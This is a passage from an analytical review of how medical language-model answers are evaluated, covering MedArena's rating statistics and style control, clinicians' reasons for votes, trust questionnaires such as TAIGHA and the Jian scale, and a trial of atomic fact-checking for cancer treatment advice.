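P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400)).

If the gap is 100 points, the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25) = 1 / 1.562 ≈ 0.64. The expected win rate is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for 400 points. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the win rate. If A and B were the only two models and A had won 16 of 25 votes, the fitted gap would be 400 × log₁₀(16/9), or about 100 points.

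With more models, the fit also uses indirect evidence. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the fitted scores imply that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Sparse votes can therefore produce a complete ranking. But this assumes that one number is enough to describe each model, which may not be true if A is better at treatment questions and C is better at letters to patients.

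The basic formula doesn't allow for ties. Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. A vote of "neither" is harder to include, because it means that both answers were bad, and the ratings measure only differences between models. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so the top model on a leaderboard could still give answers that no clinician should use.

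### About 24 votes per pair

Twelve models form 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2), so 1,571 votes average about 24 per pair. If one model is truly 100 points better than another, it should win about 15 of 24. But if the two were equally good, the first would still win 15 or more about 15% of the time. Ties further reduce the number of votes that favor either model.

The developers rank ten of the models and leave out two with too few votes. The table shows the ratings before and after an adjustment for style, which the next subsection explains.

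| Model | Rating (95% interval) | Rating with style control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1139 (1102 to 1187) | 1093 | −46 |
| GPT-4o | 1119 (1081 to 1149) | 1110 | −9 |
| Perplexity's Llama 3.1 Sonar | 1041 (999 to 1079) | 1051 | +10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1031 (986 to 1096) | 1023 | −8 |
| o3-mini | 1011 (979 to 1042) | 1022 | +11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1004 (959 to 1058) | 995 | −9 |
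| o1 | 987 (932 to 1059) | 994 | +7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 976 (928 to 1031) | 964 | −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 (834 to 943) | 932 | +50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 810 (576 to 951) | 823 | +13 |

These votes can distinguish the best models from the worst, but they are much less informative about models with adjacent ranks. The developers tested each of the nine gaps between adjacent models, and only GPT-4o's lead over Perplexity's model was significant (p = 0.047). One such result in nine tests could easily be chance. If MedArena uses the usual 400-point scale, top-ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 20-point lead over second-ranked GPT-4o means it should beat GPT-4o 53% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split would take more than 1,000 direct comparisons. The developers also name Gemini 2.5 Pro among the top three in their summary, although it is missing from the table, presumably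 because it was one of the two models with too few votes.

The choice of formula also matters when votes are scarce. MedArena publishes Elo ratings too, which start every model at the same value and adjust it a little after each vote. Gemini 1.5 Flash has an Elo rating of 979, in the middle of the ranking, but comes last by a wide margin under Bradley–Terry. The likely reason is that a model with few votes stays near its starting value under Elo, whereas a few losses can lower its Bradley–Terry score a lot.

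A ranking based on many votes can still depend on a few of them. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that most influenced a ranking, removed them and recalculated it. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. This is a worst case, since they picked the votes for their effect, and losing the same number at random would rarely matter. Rankings are most vulnerable where ratings are close, which is a concern for MedArena's top two models. Removing votes had less effect on MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written questions. MedArena also uses expert judges, but it lacks carefully written questions.

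An overall ranking may also fit few individuals. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated separate rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes each. Under Bradley–Terry, these personal rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences. Noise seems at least as good an explanation, because a typical user had about 59 queries to spread over 20 models, or 190 possible pairs. With Elo ratings, the same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43. MedArena also offers clinicians personal rankings after a minimum number of votes, but at around five votes per person, most clinicians would learn very little from them.

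### Separating style from content

A clinician may prefer an answer because it is better or because it looks better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that A wins then depends on

θ_A − θ_B + γz,

where z is a difference in style between the two answers and γ is the weight that voters give it. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates γ together with the strengths, so θ should reflect what is left once style is taken into account. Besides length, they included headers, bold text and lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone.

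On Chatbot Arena, answer length affected votes the most, and formatting had much less effect. After adjustment for both, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

The clinicians on MedArena also tended to choose longer answers. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others, a difference of 15%. But length was not a significant predictor once the analysis controlled for other style features and for which language model wrote each answer (coefficient 0.12, interval −0.07 to 0.32). Bold text had a coefficient of 0.63 (0.30 to 1.01), so each extra unit, on the scale of the analysis, raised an answer's odds of winning by 88%. Lists lowered the odds, with a coefficient of −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.05). Headers and citations had no significant effect.

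The developers' conclusion that length contributes little to how good an answer seems is stronger than the data allow, because the interval for length includes effects half as large as the estimate for bold text. If one language model always writes long answers and clinicians always like them, the fit can attribute the preference to that model's strength θ instead of to length. Only variation in length among the same model's answers helps to estimate the effect, and with 1,571 votes there may not be much of it. Bold headings often appear inside lists, so many answers have a lot of both, which makes the coefficients for bold text and lists hard to interpret separately.

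After the adjustment, the top two models swapped places and the other eight kept their order. The developers call the rankings stable, which is fair for the order because the two leaders were already statistically tied. The gaps between scores changed more. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50, so Gemini's predicted share of wins against Claude fell from 81% to 72%.

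Style control can also remove the effects of useful content. Li and colleagues at Chatbot Arena warn that their analysis is observational, and that some features, such as a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question, may both improve an answer and lengthen it. This is a serious problem for studies of explanations. If one answer to the embolism case is only "order a CT scan" and physicians prefer another that adds the reasoning about the knee replacement and the calf, an adjustment for length may attribute part of that preference to style, even though the added reasoning lets them check the advice. An experiment could avoid the problem by showing the same answer with and without bold text, or with padding of the same length in place of the reasoning.

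### The reasons clinicians gave

Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the 1,571 votes (9.7%). About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and about 10% concerned references and up-to-date guidelines. Others concerned clarity of presentation. The developers conclude that clinicians mention detail and clarity more often than factual accuracy.

People who write a reason may not be typical, and a third of 153 is only about 50 comments. A language model sorted them and was instructed to give each comment only one category. The published examples show that the choice of category could be arbitrary. One clinician thought that a model "was hallucinating about NEJM paper" (the *New England Journal of Medicine*), and the comment went under accuracy. Another wrote that a model had cited a nonexistent reference, and that comment went under references. A comment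 that a 2024 guideline had set a new threshold for starting a treatment also went under references, though many physicians would consider it a point about accuracy. Moving a dozen comments like these would bring the counts for accuracy and detail close together.

Clinicians may care a lot about accuracy even though it made up a small share of their reasons, because when both answers are correct, they have to choose on something else. This probably happened often with questions such as how to treat moderate asthma. Priorities also varied with the task. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for documentation requests, and clarity made up 60% for patient communication, though these percentages must come from few comments.

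### Do votes reward persuasive errors?

MedArena records which answers clinicians prefer, and its developers acknowledge that people may prefer incorrect but persuasive ones. Clinicians are usually expected to notice such errors because they are experts, and some did. One clinician pointed out that an image showed a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and that one of the models had described something that was not there. Another rejected both models' readings of a slide; one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

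Such comments show that experts can catch errors, but not how many they miss, because a clinician who overlooks an error leaves no comment about it. The time clinicians spent on each pair is more informative. It averaged 2.5 minutes, but the median was 55 seconds. Two answers of typical length total roughly 8,000 characters, or about 1,300 words, which takes around five minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so at least half of the votes probably came from people who had skimmed. Fifty-five seconds is also too short to check a dose or look up a reference. Even so, these clinicians took much more care than most visitors to Chatbot Arena, and they may read such answers the same way at work.

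The clinicians also asked their own questions. Some were probably testing the models on things they already knew, and would have been good judges of the answers. Others asked because they did not know the answer, so they were less able to notice a mistake. The published data do not separate these groups.

Other studies also give some reason to worry. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers, and report a troubling bias in how these raters judged answers with factual errors. The hospital physicians who rated o1 were no less satisfied with its answers even though most of its citations did not exist.

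Preference and benchmark results can also conflict for the same product. In the comparison by 149 physicians, OpenEvidence won on all five questions they answered, including accuracy, and its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 to 39 percentage points on the real clinical queries. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports on a contested study in which general models outperformed OpenEvidence on benchmarks. The two studies used different questions as well as different judges, so the conflict does not prove that the physicians rewarded style, but it does make either result hard to trust on its own.

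The clinicians' votes are reasonable evidence of which answers they find useful, but weak evidence of which are correct. Asking about accuracy separately, as the OpenEvidence study did, helps a little. Researchers can only count the errors readers miss if they know where the errors are, which usually means planting them.

### Side by side and one at a time

A physician at work usually sees one answer. If people judge an explanation differently when another is next to it, votes between two answers may not predict how a physician will react to one alone.

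In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on 99 people. Participants imagined they were reporters choosing a headline, with suggestions from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some suggestions came with an explanation before or after the headline. Others came with an explanation the researchers had told the model to fake, or with only a claim to have thought deeply. Participants first saw 11 responses one at a time and rated their agreement with three statements about each, such as "This response makes sense" and "I trust this assistant". They then ranked small groups of the same responses by trustworthiness, and repeated the whole procedure with a second article.

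Ratings did not differ significantly between the types of response on any statement (p = 0.60 for trust), and the averages were all close to 4 out of 5. In the rankings, nearly every difference was significant. People ranked responses with genuine explanations above those with fake ones, and responses with fake explanations above those that merely claimed deep thought.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading explanations when they have something to compare them with, but are poor at it otherwise. The result may have simpler causes. People ranking responses have to put one above another, however slight the difference. If everyone found A very slightly more trustworthy than B, they might all rate both 4 but rank A first. The questions also differed, since participants rated their trust in the assistant but ranked the responses. Participants also always did the ratings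 first, so they were reading the responses for the second time when they ranked them.

The claim about misleading explanations is also weak because a model told to invent a false explanation may write a strange one, and readers may mark it down for its strangeness without detecting anything about how the headline was produced. As Sharma and colleagues concede, nobody knows whether the supposedly genuine explanations were faithful either. The rankings do show that people reacted to differences in the text, and that they trusted a fake explanation more than no explanation, even when the same group included better ones.

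The effect of the format is plausible, although the study is old for this field and choosing a headline has little in common with treating a patient. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found a similar effect when a language model judged 7,000 pairs of answers. The model tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer separately, but only 3.9% when it compared the two directly. Direct comparison also raised its effective accuracy in picking the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%. The separate scores had been too coarse to record differences that the model could detect. The same may be true of people using a five-point scale, although the paper also cites evidence that comparison can amplify a judge's biases.

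But comparison does not reliably lead people to the better answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers to general questions, such as how other frauds compare with Ponzi schemes. The answers came from a system that retrieves documents and writes from them. One answer in each pair drew on relevant sources that covered the question well, while the other used no sources or covered only one aspect. Workers rated which answer they trusted more, on a five-point scale from one answer to the other, and then judged the same pair again with explanations attached.

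Without explanations, they favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons (28%). The scale had a middle option, so chance was below 50%. Still, in most cases, seeing the answers side by side was not enough for them to favour the better one. Their comments resemble those on MedArena. They often chose the weaker answer because it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered practical steps.

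With explanations, the number rose to 165 (55%). In 69 comparisons, workers switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Links from individual statements to their sources accounted for 27 of the switches, lists of supporting passages accounted for 23, and notes on the answer's coverage of the topic accounted for 19.

Unlike a model's own account of its reasoning, these explanations were always truthful and identified the weaker answer. In one, the response was described as "not supported by verifiable references". Such a strong hint makes it more surprising that workers still failed to choose the better answer 45% of the time. Some workers said that sources did not matter for a subjective question, which is reasonable for a question such as which Marvel film is best. An answer without sources can also be correct, so part of what Łajewska and Balog call quality is whether a reader could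 check the answer.

Only 21 workers made the 300 comparisons, and the six who completed every task made 180 of them. Workers always saw the explanations after their first judgement, and no control group judged the same pairs twice without explanations, so a second look alone may have caused some of the switches. A replication could add that group and attach equally confident explanations to both answers, which is closer to what a clinician sees when two models disagree.

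## Building and testing a short trust questionnaire

A clinician who picks one of two answers may trust neither, so researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) describe building and testing a ten-statement questionnaire for members of the public who have just received health advice from a language model.

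### From 60 statements to ten

Kopka and colleagues first defined trust as willingness to follow advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as a protective stance against advice one expects to do harm. Each has a cognitive part (beliefs about the outcome) and an affective part (feelings such as comfort or unease). They used GPT-4.1 to write 60 candidate statements from these definitions. Software then represented the meaning of each statement as a list of numbers, removed near-duplicates and dropped statements that did not group reliably with others of the same kind. This left 28 statements before any participant had answered them.

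Ten experts, mostly postdoctoral researchers in medicine, psychology and computing, rated the relevance of each statement. Kopka and colleagues followed a common rule and kept a statement only if at least eight of the ten experts considered it relevant, which eliminated eight statements. They also wanted the experts to be unanimous about at least 80% of the statements they kept. The experts were unanimous about only nine of the remaining 20, so they removed the ten that had exactly eight votes. This left five statements for trust and five for distrust. Thirty lay people then checked the wording, and each statement was clear to at least 28 of them.

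The experts had read the theory before they voted, so their votes show that the statements fit the theory, not that the theory describes trust well. In the final set, four of the five distrust statements are about feeling uncomfortable, distressed, tense or uneasy, and only one expresses a belief, that following the advice "could pose health risks". A physician who calmly concludes that the advice about the embolism is wrong could disagree with the four statements about feelings and end up with a low distrust score.

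### What factor analysis adds

For the main test, 385 UK adults recruited online each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms. They chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor in the next few days and looking after the problem at home. They then read advice from OpenAI's o3, chose again and filled in the questionnaire.

Kopka and colleagues used factor analysis to check whether the ten answers reflected two attitudes or one. The method starts from the correlations between answers. People who "feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" mostly also believe it will help them make good decisions. The simplest explanation is that one attitude, called a factor, influences both answers. Each statement has a loading, which measures how closely it follows the factor. If two statements depend on the same factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. TAIGHA's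 loadings ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. Two typical trust statements, each with a loading of about 0.86, should therefore correlate at about 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The actual average was 0.75.

Suppose a questionnaire pairs a trust statement with a distrust statement, such as "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account." If distrust is simply low trust, a single factor influences both answers, and they should correlate at about −0.74. If trust and distrust are separate factors, 0.74 must be multiplied by the correlation between them, which Kopka and colleagues estimated at −0.84, giving a predicted correlation of about −0.62.

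The statistical case for two factors rests on this difference between −0.74 and −0.62. It is far too large to be chance in a sample of almost 400 people, and the one-factor model fitted significantly worse. But the two factors correlate at −0.84, so they share about 70% of their variance, and most people who scored high on one scored low on the other.

### Trust scores and following advice

Kopka and colleagues could not measure reliance when the AI's recommendation matched a participant's first choice, as it often did. They therefore looked only at the 146 people whose first choice differed from the recommendation, and recorded whether these participants switched to it. Trust scores correlated with switching at r = 0.35 (interval 0.20 to 0.49). Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) had reported a correlation of 0.37 in a preprint with the same title.

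Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share, which is 14% for 0.37 and 12% for 0.35. The rest of the variation in who switched is unrelated to the trust score and may come from how sure people were of their first choice, what they knew about the symptoms, or chance. If half of the 146 people switched, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that roughly 64% of those in the upper half of trust scores switched, compared with 36% of those in the lower half. The score is therefore useful for comparing large groups, but it is a poor predictor of what one person will do.

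The same trust scores correlated at 0.67 with an older and more general trust questionnaire, so the two share about 45% of their variance. TAIGHA scores predict people's answers on the older questionnaire much better than they predict whether people took the advice. Some of the overlap probably arises because the same people filled in both sets of rating scales in one sitting.

Even the 12% may overstate how well trust predicts behaviour, because participants filled in the questionnaire after making their second choice. People who had just changed their minds to agree with the AI had a reason to say they trusted it. Asking about trust before the second choice would avoid this, although it might prompt people to think harder about whether to follow the advice. The analysis also counted every switch towards the AI as reliance, whether or not the advice was right, so the correlation does not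 show whether people who trusted the AI more made better decisions.

Kopka and colleagues conclude that TAIGHA is more closely associated with reliance than existing general scales. TAIGHA correlated with switching at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the older questionnaire and 0.07 for a measure of general tendency to trust technology. The difference between 0.35 and 0.24 is suggestive, but a rough test based on the published correlations gives p ≈ 0.09.

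### The four-statement version

Many studies measure trust only as a secondary outcome and have no room for a ten-statement questionnaire. TAIGHA-S, the short form, has two statements for trust and two for distrust, with one belief and one feeling in each pair. Kopka and colleagues chose the statements that correlated most strongly with the rest of their subscale. In one case, the chosen statement had a loading of 0.89 and the alternative had 0.88.

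The short trust score correlates at 0.96 with the full one, but this isn't strong evidence that little has been lost, because the full score includes the two short-form statements and all five are very similar. When five statements have an average correlation of 0.75 with each other, a score from almost any two of them will correlate at about 0.96 with the total. The more useful result is that the short and full scores had the same correlation with switching, 0.35. Both results come from the sample that Kopka and colleagues used to choose the statements, so the short form still needs to be tested on new people.

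The similarity of the statements also limits what the full scale measures, and Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that its range is narrow. They designed it to measure a reaction to one piece of advice, and it doesn't cover, for example, whether people trust the company behind the system.

### The scale that most researchers use

The older questionnaire in the comparison is the most widely used measure of trust in automation. It has 12 statements and goes by several names, including the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues first presented it in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and published it in a journal in 2000.

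Jian and colleagues built their trust questionnaire from single words. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English judged which words related to trust. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust, and another 30 people compared all 435 pairs of the 30 highest-rated words. Jian and colleagues grouped the words into clusters by similarity and based the questionnaire's statements on the clusters. For example, a cluster containing "honesty", "promise", "reliability", "friendship" and "love" became the statement "The system is reliable."

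Nobody in these studies used the finished statements to rate a system. The HRI Scale Database catalogues questionnaires about robots and automation, and its expert reviewers note in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that it is unclear whether the statements were ever tested. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal. They suggested validating it by making a system worse and checking that people both relied on it less and rated it lower.

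Other researchers adopted the scale anyway, and Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found at least 100 reports that used it unaltered. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, they also found that it skews answers towards positive ratings. The order of the statements may affect answers too. The five distrust statements, starting with "The system is deceptive", come before the seven trust statements. Opening with an accusation could make people suspicious of a system or lead them to defend it. An experiment that gave some people the original order and others a shuffled one could measure the effect. Shuffling would also help with factor analysis, since people may answer statements alike just because they are next to each other.

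*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than half of publications modify the trust questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". It also cites evidence that people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called, so even this small change could affect their answers. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Researchers who change the wording are supposed to test the scale again, but they rarely do. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI" in their own study, but they tested the modified scale.

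### Three statements instead of twelve

A 12-statement questionnaire interrupts people's work, so researchers usually give it once, at the end of a task. This makes it hard to follow how trust changes after a system makes an error. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, shortened the Jian scale to three statements, which they call the S-TIAS:

- I am confident in the AI assistant.
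- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

McGrath and colleagues first gave the full 12-statement scale to two groups of 270 Americans. Each person read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. In the first group, the system performed either well or badly. In the second, it acted either with or without integrity. The researchers then compared the statements on how well each matched the rest of the scale and how closely it correlated with people's intention to use the system. The three statements they chose ranked near the top for most systems. None of the three mentions integrity or measures distrust.

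Two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, compared the short version with the full one. Half of the participants answered three statements and half answered twelve. Participants reported significantly higher trust on both versions when the assistant performed well and when it acted with integrity. The short version picked up the effect of integrity even though none of its statements are about integrity.

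This evidence is useful, and TAIGHA has no equivalent because Kopka and colleagues did not compare good advice with bad. But the descriptions differed starkly. In the first two studies, the effects on the full scale ranged from d = 1.5 to 2.5, two to three times the conventional threshold for a large effect. An experiment on explanations may need to detect much smaller differences, such as the difference between a reasoning summary and a list of sources.

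The S-TIAS also predicted whether people intended to follow the assistant's recommendations. Its standardised coefficient was 0.75 in the study of performance, close to the full scale's 0.83, and it predicted intentions slightly better than the full scale in the study of integrity. However, one of the intention statements was "I would follow the system's recommendation", and anyone who has just agreed that they can trust the assistant will probably agree with that too. McGrath and colleagues also used these intention statements to choose the three items, although they tested the shortened scale on new people.

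The full Jian scale gave very different results for intentions and behaviour. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, the scale and a few background variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions. In Kopka and colleagues' data, the scale shared about 6% of its variance with actual switching. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because McGrath and colleagues described both good and bad systems, which creates large differences in trust, whereas all of Kopka and colleagues' participants got advice from the same model. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat a stated intention as a substitute for a decision. McGrath and colleagues also call for tests against behaviour.

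### Is distrust just low trust?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites on one dimension, because ratings for the two correlated at about −0.95 across their 96 words. But this correlation shows only that words close in meaning to "trust", such as "honesty", are far from "distrust". A person could still trust a system in some respects and distrust it in others.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the question on 1,485 Americans. Each watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, and filled in the Jian scale after each. One system worked properly and the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian.

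A one-factor model fitted the answers badly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, but not well on every measure. RMSEA, an index of misfit, fell from 0.157 to 0.103, but Scharowski and colleagues' own standard was below 0.06. They recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and strongly advise against combining them.

An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), includes an exploratory analysis, in which software sorts the statements into groups that the researchers haven't specified in advance. The table shows six of the 12 loadings. All are positive because the researchers reversed the answers to the distrust statements.

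| Statement | Loading on trust | Loading on distrust |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident in the AI | 0.92 | below 0.20 |
| I can trust the AI | 0.92 | below 0.20 |
| I am familiar with the AI | 0.56 | below 0.20 |
| The AI is deceptive | below 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The AI behaves in an underhanded manner | below 0.20 | 0.87 |
| I am wary of the AI | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The statement about wariness belongs to neither group, which makes sense because a careful physician may be wary of every source, including those she trusts. The statement about familiarity also fits poorly, because people can be very familiar with a system they know is bad. The earlier version recommended dropping both statements, but the published version keeps them.

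McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they still averaged all 12 answers because the scale as a whole was internally consistent. They add that the second factor may be an artefact of mixing positive and negative statements. Some people read negative statements carelessly or find them harder to answer, and this alone can make those statements form a separate factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has produced spurious factors in usability questionnaires. They argue, however, that theory gives independent reasons to separate trust from distrust, which it did not for the usability factors.

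They also report that pleasant emotions were moderately related to trust but only weakly to distrust, which would be odd if distrust were simply the opposite of trust. But a general tendency among participants to give high answers could produce the same pattern, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. A more direct test would add negatively worded statements about low trust, such as "I would not rely on this advice", and check whether they group with the trust statements or the distrust ones.

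The average scores in the experiment do little to support separating trust from distrust. When the chatbot failed, trust was 2.57 points lower than when it worked, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. A researcher using either score alone would have reached the same conclusion about these systems.

### What averaging loses

Averaging can still hide differences between people. Suppose two physicians use TAIGHA's five-point scale to rate a system's advice to order a CT scan. The first has never used the system and has no strong opinion, so she gives every statement a 2. The second thinks the scan would settle the diagnosis but worries that the contrast dye could harm the patient's kidneys, so she gives every statement a 4. To combine the scores, a researcher reverses the distrust answers, changing 2 to 4 and 4 to 2. Both physicians then average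 3, even though the first needs more information about the system and the second needs a test of the patient's kidneys.

Scharowski and colleagues similarly point out that a person may rightly trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its searches for scientific papers. They cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

Averaging the trust and distrust scores can also weaken the link with behaviour. In Kopka and colleagues' data, trust correlated with switching at 0.35 and distrust at only −0.19. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that combining them would give a correlation of about 0.28. Because the two scores are closely related, few people are likely to be high or low on both, so many studies would lose little by averaging. But reporting both scores takes no extra work, and readers can average them later.

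### Home-made questions

Many researchers write their own trust questions instead of using a validated scale or a short form. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that counted 30 published scales for trust in technology but found that researchers most often wrote their own, and many of these had a single question. Kopka and colleagues describe the same practice in applied research and offer TAIGHA-S as an alternative.

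A single question is sometimes nearly as precise as several. TAIGHA's trust statements are so similar that using only one should lower the correlation with switching from 0.35 to about 0.31. The larger problem is that nobody else uses the same question. If one hospital asks whether physicians "trust" a system and another asks whether they are "comfortable" with it, a difference between the results may come from the wording. Readers also need to know exactly what was asked, and papers don't always describe their methods fully. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 health papers from their review because the descriptions of the user studies lacked necessary details.

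### Agreeable, helpful and inexpert participants

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Someone who answers 6 out of 7 to everything scores 6 for trust on the S-TIAS, because all three statements are positive, and can't be distinguished from someone who trusts the system. On TAIGHA, someone who answers 4 out of 5 throughout scores 4 for both trust and distrust, which a researcher could mistake for genuine ambivalence like the second physician's. The best argument for averaging the two scores is that it cancels this bias. The bias could also help create the second factor, since it pushes trust and distrust scores in the same direction and makes them look less like opposites.

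Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Guessing was easy in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, where each person saw one system succeed and another fail and answered questions about trust after each. McGrath and colleagues showed each person only one description, which hides the comparison. But a person who reads about an unreliable assistant and then rates its reliability can still tell which answer is expected. Explanation studies have the same problem if participants see a system first without explanations and then with them. It helps to show each person only one version and to record participants' decisions before mentioning trust.

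The participants in all three validation projects were members of the public, which suits TAIGHA's stated purpose. Kopka and colleagues suggest that it could also be used to evaluate systems for clinicians, but they leave the necessary tests to future studies. Some statements would need rewriting first. For example, a physician deciding for someone else would interpret "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions" differently from a patient.

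Other statements might keep their wording but work differently for physicians than for patients. Physicians learn not to depend on a single source, so one might hesitate to "feel positive about relying" on advice that she intends to follow. A patient who trusts the advice equally could then score higher. Researchers check for this by testing measurement invariance, which is whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers regardless of group. Kopka and colleagues did not run this test even between men and women or between levels of education, because some of their groups were too small.

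The mismatch between participants and users is common in medical studies. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked the knowledge the task required, as when people without medical training evaluate breast cancer predictions. A trust score from such people may be reliable, meaning that their answers are consistent, but still poorly predict how an oncologist would respond.

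## Clinicians rate their trust in cancer treatment advice

Most of the people who tested the trust questionnaires had no medical training. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians rated their trust in a language model's cancer treatment advice, justified in different ways. The trial was designed to test atomic fact-checking, which splits each recommendation into single claims and links every claim to a treatment guideline. This raised the proportion of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5% (d = 0.94). More traditional forms of transparency had effects of 0.25 to 0.50.

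### How the software checks each claim

An overlapping team describes the method in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026), and calls the trial a practical application of it. Suppose an oncologist asks how to treat a woman with HER2-positive breast cancer, a type that often responds to the drug trastuzumab. The software then takes five steps:

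1. It retrieves the seven guideline passages closest in meaning to the question, and a language model drafts an answer from them.
2. The model splits the draft into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone could check on their own, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer." A typical answer contains seven.
3. The software retrieves seven new passages for each fact, and the model labels the fact true or false. The question also counts as evidence, because no guideline mentions this particular patient.
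4. The model rewrites the false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections.

The model creates the links by picking the guideline passage that best supports each fact. This explanation is post hoc, but the oncologist can check each claim against a source outside the model.

GPT-4o caught only 46% to 52% of the false facts on the three question sets that Vladika and colleagues had not used to tune the checking method. The 80% detection rate for hallucinations (invented statements) in their abstract comes from another model, MedGemma, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o caught 50% of hallucinations on those questions and 25% in real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Hallucinations were rare, so their detection rates are based on only a few facts.

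If 10 of 100 claims are false, a checker that catches half of them will correct five and approve the other five. The oncologist would see those five with guideline links, just like the true claims. The links can also point to the wrong passage. The model's first choice was correct in 75% of cases, so an answer with seven claims would have about two wrong links. The right passage was among its top three choices 92% of the time, which is a good reason to show more than one.

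Checking claims one at a time also cannot reveal what an answer leaves out. For example, trastuzumab can damage the heart. If the patient has heart failure and the answer does not mention this risk, every claim may be true and correctly linked, but the advice could still harm her.

One scientist, supervised by the researcher who wrote the prompts, judged that the method made 50% of answers in the tumour-board cases better and 7.5% worse. In a separate, stricter test with blinded physicians, it improved 10% of answers and made none worse. Clinicians therefore have some reason to trust fact-checked advice more, though the stricter test suggests that this reason is modest.

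### How large is 0.94?

An effect of d = 0.94 means the average rating rose by almost one standard deviation. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of fact-checked advice would be higher than a randomly chosen baseline rating about 75% of the time. For the older forms of transparency, the figure would be 57% to 64%.

The percentages of clinicians expressing trust are harder to interpret because they depend on which ratings count as trust. An increase of 0.94 standard deviations would raise the share by 33 percentage points, from 50% to 83%, if half of the baseline ratings met the cut-off, but a stricter cut-off could make the gain only 19 points, from 5% to 24%. Starting from 26.9%, the share would rise to 63%, which is close to the 66.5% that Adams and colleagues report, so their two main results are consistent.

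They also describe a "dose-response gradient" among the older forms of transparency, meaning that more transparency went with more trust. We would expect this if clinicians were weighing the evidence, but also if they were simply impressed by the amount of supporting material.

### 7,476 ratings from 356 people

The trial produced 7,476 ratings, or 21 per clinician. Ratings from the same clinician are not independent, because a clinician who distrusts chatbots will probably give low ratings to most of what she reads. After the first few, her remaining ratings add little information.

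The design effect measures how much precision a study loses in this way. If each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

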